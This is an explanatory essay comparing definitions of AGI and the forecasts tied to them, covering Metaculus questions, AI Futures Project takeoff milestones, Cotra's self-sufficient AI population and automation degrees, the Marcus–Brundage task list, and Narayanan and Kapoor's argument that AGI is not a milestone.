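| Strong | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent | Works from instructions written for people |
| Strong | Score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam and 90% on average | None |
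| Strong | Score 90% on APPS, a set of programming problems | One attempt per problem |

The time limits apply to the conversation and the practice, not to computing. A system could run on a thousand chips during its two-hour Turing test, and no clause limits its cost. The 100-hour limit on the Atari game is closer to ARC Prize's count of moves, because it restricts how much experience the system gets before it has to play well.

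The strong question requires a system to pass the Turing test "reliably" but accepts a single demonstration, so a system that passes one time in five could qualify by chance. The programming test is stricter because the system can't submit several answers and keep the best.

The rules don't list the tools a system may use. The main restriction is that it must be a "single unified software system". *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the strong question, repeats this requirement. Under the original rules, a unified system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while it builds the car. The requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs, one for each test.

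The rule is harder to apply to a language model that passes the written tests but hands the model car task to a separately trained robot controller. If people built the controller for this purpose, the combination looks like the bundle the rule excludes. If the language model trained the controller itself, the combination has a much better claim to be one system. The question dates from 2020, when hardly anyone had to consider the second case.

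### What the Metaculus dates measure

Over the past year the strong question's date has moved about three years closer, while the weak question's date has hardly changed.

| Question | Late October 2025 | Around mid-2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 | Not available |
| Strong | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 | 15 April 2030 |

The mid-2026 figures come from Metaculus, and the last comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. They are medians with wide uncertainty. In mid-2026, the middle half of the forecast for the strong question ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

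The wording of the weak question may explain why its forecast hasn't moved. The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019, so somebody would have to organise a comparable contest or persuade Metaculus that another test was close enough. The date is therefore partly a forecast of when people will run the test. The strong question probably depends a great deal on robotics, since the model car is the only one of its four tests that requires hands. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and still agree with Metaculus about 2030.

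On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. Counting from September 2027, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before the site's date for a "general" AI system. Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered this one, compared with about 1,900 for the question about a "general" system. But superintelligence could come first because that question's definition of "general" includes robotic assembly of a model Ferrari, and an AI could surpass everyone at mental work before any robot could do that.

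### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, divides AI progress beyond today's systems into stages. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) defined four of them for the scenario *AI 2027*. The last column gives their estimate of how much faster AI software would improve at each stage than if people worked without AI.

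| Milestone | Ability | Speed and copies | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder on coding for AI research | 30 times as fast; 30 copies per human researcher | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human AI researcher | Same | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | Same | 250 times |
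| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every mental task | Roughly the same | 2,000 times |

The definition of a superhuman coder specifies more than almost any definition of AGI. It identifies the tasks and the people the AI is compared with, and it requires the company to run all the copies on 5% of its computing budget. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 copies. Since each finishes its tasks 30 times as fast as the best coder, together they would do as much coding as 900,000 people of that ability. The definition doesn't specify tools or scaffolds, and it requires this speed only on average.

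Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that that much coding would speed up research only about fivefold, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. If coding took up half of a project's time, even instant coding would only double its pace. A fivefold speedup would also require a company to reorganise its work around code that is quick to produce.

"Vastly better" is also defined, using the gap between a company's best and median researchers. If the best researcher is worth four median ones, a superintelligent researcher must be worth 16 of the best, which is that factor of four applied twice. Superintelligence applies the same idea to every mental task, but takes the median across the whole profession instead of one company. Nobody could measure this precisely, since there is no agreed way to decide that one mathematician is worth four others.

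The speed-ups explain why the forecast moves so quickly from one stage to the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people alone would need 19 years to turn a superhuman AI researcher into a superintelligent one. That work would take nine months at 25 times the normal pace, or four weeks at 250 times. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, they expected superintelligence in April 2028, but their 80% range ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They acknowledged that the forecast relied heavily on intuition.

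### Milestones based on a choice

The group later replaced some of these numbers with a choice a company might make. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses an *Automated Coder* to mark the full automation of coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets this milestone at the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Similarly, the superhuman AI researcher milestone now requires that a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

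This approach accounts for speed, cost and number of copies without requiring a figure for each. A company might still choose a slow AI system over its engineers if the system were cheap enough to run in large numbers. But no sensible company will ever face that choice, since it can keep both, so forecasters have to infer what it would choose.

Time horizons turned out to be a poor way to make that inference. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up and assume that the remainder keeps doubling, so a speed-up of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. The speed-up is more closely related to the milestone than a time horizon is, but the method depends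 on estimating it well.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029.

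METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

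They checked the date for the AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or judgement about experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
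| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimated speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. Several of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so a mistake about Anthropic could shift them together. METR's estimate was also very uncertain. The February date moved later when Lifland and colleagues required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well, because this implied slower growth.

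In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks forecasters who sharply changed their forecasts after the METR report should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. He also distinguishes six things people may mean by a "timeline", including the time until a system has some ability, until it affects the physical world, until people can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. A forecast for the first could be right even if the last never happened.

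### One survey, two dates

The wording of a question alone can change forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in January 2024, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in autumn 2023. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

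An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, because both questions were about what would be feasible. Perhaps people pictured a particular nurse or judge when they read "occupation", and something small that a computer might do when they read "task".

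Both forecasts were made before the systems discussed here existed and are now mainly of historical interest. But the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about any single survey date. The forecasts also changed quickly. The previous year's survey gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) gives separate estimates for two milestones. It estimates 2031 to 2034 for "digital" AGI, which covers knowledge work and software engineering, and a median between 2038 and 2048 for AI that transforms the economy. It also argues that most disputes about AGI dates are about definitions. That goes too far as a general explanation, since Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree about 2027 even though they use the same milestone.

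### Could AI survive without us?

Shortly before January 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) disagreed because Opus couldn't, for example, run a vending machine profitably, but she didn't find the argument very interesting. She attributed such failures partly to weak memory and an inability to learn on the job, and doubted that a better scaffold would remove them all. She thought people were tempted to water down the term "AGI" because AI was already fairly general and fairly intelligent.

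Her replacement is a *self-sufficient AI population*, meaning AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. As Planned Obsolescence sets out, they would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips from it and build robots to do the physical work. They would also have to find new materials as the old ones ran out, which would eventually require new science.

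This milestone sets extreme test conditions. The AI may use every tool on Earth, but it gets no human help and must keep succeeding to survive. The result also depends on what people have already built, so a system with all the necessary abilities could still fail if people had not given it enough robots.

Cotra considers that dependence an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work quickly once AI can do it, and anyone who doubts this disagrees with her substantively about the future. The milestone also bears directly on the risk of AI killing everyone, because AI systems that did so before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. In January she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

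Nobody can run the full test. A company could try a small part of it by keeping people out of one chip factory for a month, but success there would be little evidence that the mines and power stations that supply it could run without people too. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining people are essential.

### Three degrees of automation

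In a later post, Planned Obsolescence sets out milestones that companies could reach sooner. The milestones are based on comparing what would happen to an industry's output if the people disappeared with what would happen if the machines did.

- *Adequacy*: machines can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- *Parity*: losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: output would rise if the people left.

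Farming hasn't even reached adequacy, because yields would fall to zero without people, even though losing tractors and other machines might cut them by more than 90%. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner can only slow a chess program down. The Automated Coder milestone is essentially parity for software engineering. It is much less demanding than its name suggests, because engineers could still be better than AI at important parts of the job.

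Cotra applies all three degrees to AI research and to the production of AI, including chips and power, which gives six milestones. She expected adequacy in research within a couple of years and wouldn't have been totally shocked if it had already happened. She thought parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more. Her forecasts for AI research alone therefore span about three years, depending on which degree is meant.

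Her odds for the end of 2026 varied even more. In Planned Obsolescence, she gave 10% for nearly full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that beats top human experts and 2.5% for self-sufficient AI. Someone could call any of these AGI. Her forecasts for software soon looked too cautious. In January she expected a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she had raised that to more than 100 hours.

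### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027. Their list has more conditions than most definitions of AGI.

| Task | Condition |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it | No reviews |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | No reviews |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries | No obvious inventions |
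| Learn the basics of almost any new video game and solve original puzzles in it | A few minutes or hours |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | No invented cases |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of code from a description in ordinary language | No bugs; not just existing libraries joined together |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | Little or no human help |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | Little or no human help |
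| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Little or no human help |
| Convert any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | None |

Three of the ten tasks require prize-winning work: the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. The pass mark is eight, so a system must complete at least one of these to pass. Few people could do that, and probably nobody could do eight of the ten. Passing would therefore be good evidence of generality, but a system that failed could still be as general as a person.

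According to AGI Society, Marcus referred to this list when he answered Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived. Some of Astra's results are relevant to the list. Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games and converted the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, although the list's condition covers "any published proof", not just one. Judges would also have to decide what counts as Pulitzer quality, so the test would be partly subjective even though its conditions on time and help are clear.

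### The same future with two AGI dates

Suppose two forecasters, Maya and Tomas, expect exactly the same things to happen.

| Year | What both expect |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI beats skilled professionals at nearly all computer work, using scaffolds that people built for each job |
| 2029 | It does so with scaffolds it builds for itself |
| 2030 | The leading AI company could lose all its researchers and slow down by less than 25% |
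| 2032 | A robot assembles the model Ferrari |
| 2037 | AI does half of all office work |

Maya judges AGI by ability and allows any scaffold, so she expects it in 2028. Tomas counts AGI only once AI is doing the work, so he expects it in 2037. They don't disagree about anything that will happen, so no experiment could show that one of them is wrong, even though their dates are nine years apart. A third forecaster who required self-built scaffolds would say 2029, and Metaculus's strong question would probably resolve in 2032.

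If Maya and Tomas each gave a date for every row, they would see this immediately. A single AGI date can also hide disagreement. If Tomas came to expect everything four years earlier and Maya five years later, both would give 2033 as their AGI date but expect very different futures.

Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten had a similar difficulty when they tried to arrange a bet. One of them defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs. In his central scenario, up to ten years could then pass before AI actually did half of those jobs. A bet on employment in 2030 could therefore fail to test his prediction about AGI.

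### Whether a threshold is worth defining

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI Snake Oil, think AGI is not a milestone under any definition. They made their case in 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's o3 a kind of AGI:

1. People care about AGI because of what it would do to the economy and to their safety.
2. Those effects depend on products, training, laws and changes in how organisations work, which took decades for electricity and computers.
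3. Nothing in particular therefore has to happen when a system crosses a threshold.
4. A company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was impossible to miss and had immediate effects. They also object to each way of defining AGI. A definition based on effects can't be tested in a laboratory. One based on understanding requires us to see inside the system, and one based on benchmarks encourages companies to train for the benchmarks.

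Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between *capability* and *power* helps explain why some of these definitions are hard to test. Capability is what a system can do, while power depends on what people let it do. An AI might know how to run a drug trial, but it can't do a medical researcher's job if the law forbids it from experimenting on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" for mixing the two, because the definition includes permission to order materials and direct experiments. Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI mixes the two deliberately.

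Step 2 is least convincing for AI research. A hospital needs approval and new procedures before it can rely on an AI system, but an AI company can give one to its researchers the day it works. Cotra doubts that adoption in the AI industry would lag ability by more than a couple of years. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the effect there is already large. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improving AI is possible and want early warning of it, but argue that definitions of AGI don't provide this. They are right about most definitions, but the AI Futures Project designed its milestones to give that warning.

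Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A threshold can be useful because people have agreed to act when something crosses it, even if the systems on either side are almost the same. A speed limit, for example, needs a number even though nothing sudden happens to a car at 30 miles an hour.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has another reply to sceptics: a target can be clear from a distance and vague close up. A plane passenger can see London ahead, even though nobody on the ground could say exactly where it begins. Similarly, "AGI" was clear enough in 2015 for deciding whether to prepare for much more capable machines, but in 2026 it is a poor guide to whether Astra qualifies and Sol doesn't. Irving's point supports using the word for a general direction, but a contract needs a definition precise enough to decide whether a particular system qualifies.

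Contrary to step 4, Microsoft and OpenAI's contract did attach business consequences to a declaration of AGI. But the companies eventually replaced the AGI trigger with dates, which anyone can check. Dates work for a licence because its owner mainly needs to know when it ends, but they would not work for a safety policy, since a dangerous ability may arrive earlier or later than expected.

A safety policy therefore needs a threshold tied to the specific danger it addresses. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is an example, and a policy on cyberattacks would need a different one. A system could cross either threshold without meeting anyone's definition of AGI. Policy writers also have to decide how much tool use and scaffolding to allow in the test. They should probably allow a lot, because an attacker will use whatever works.
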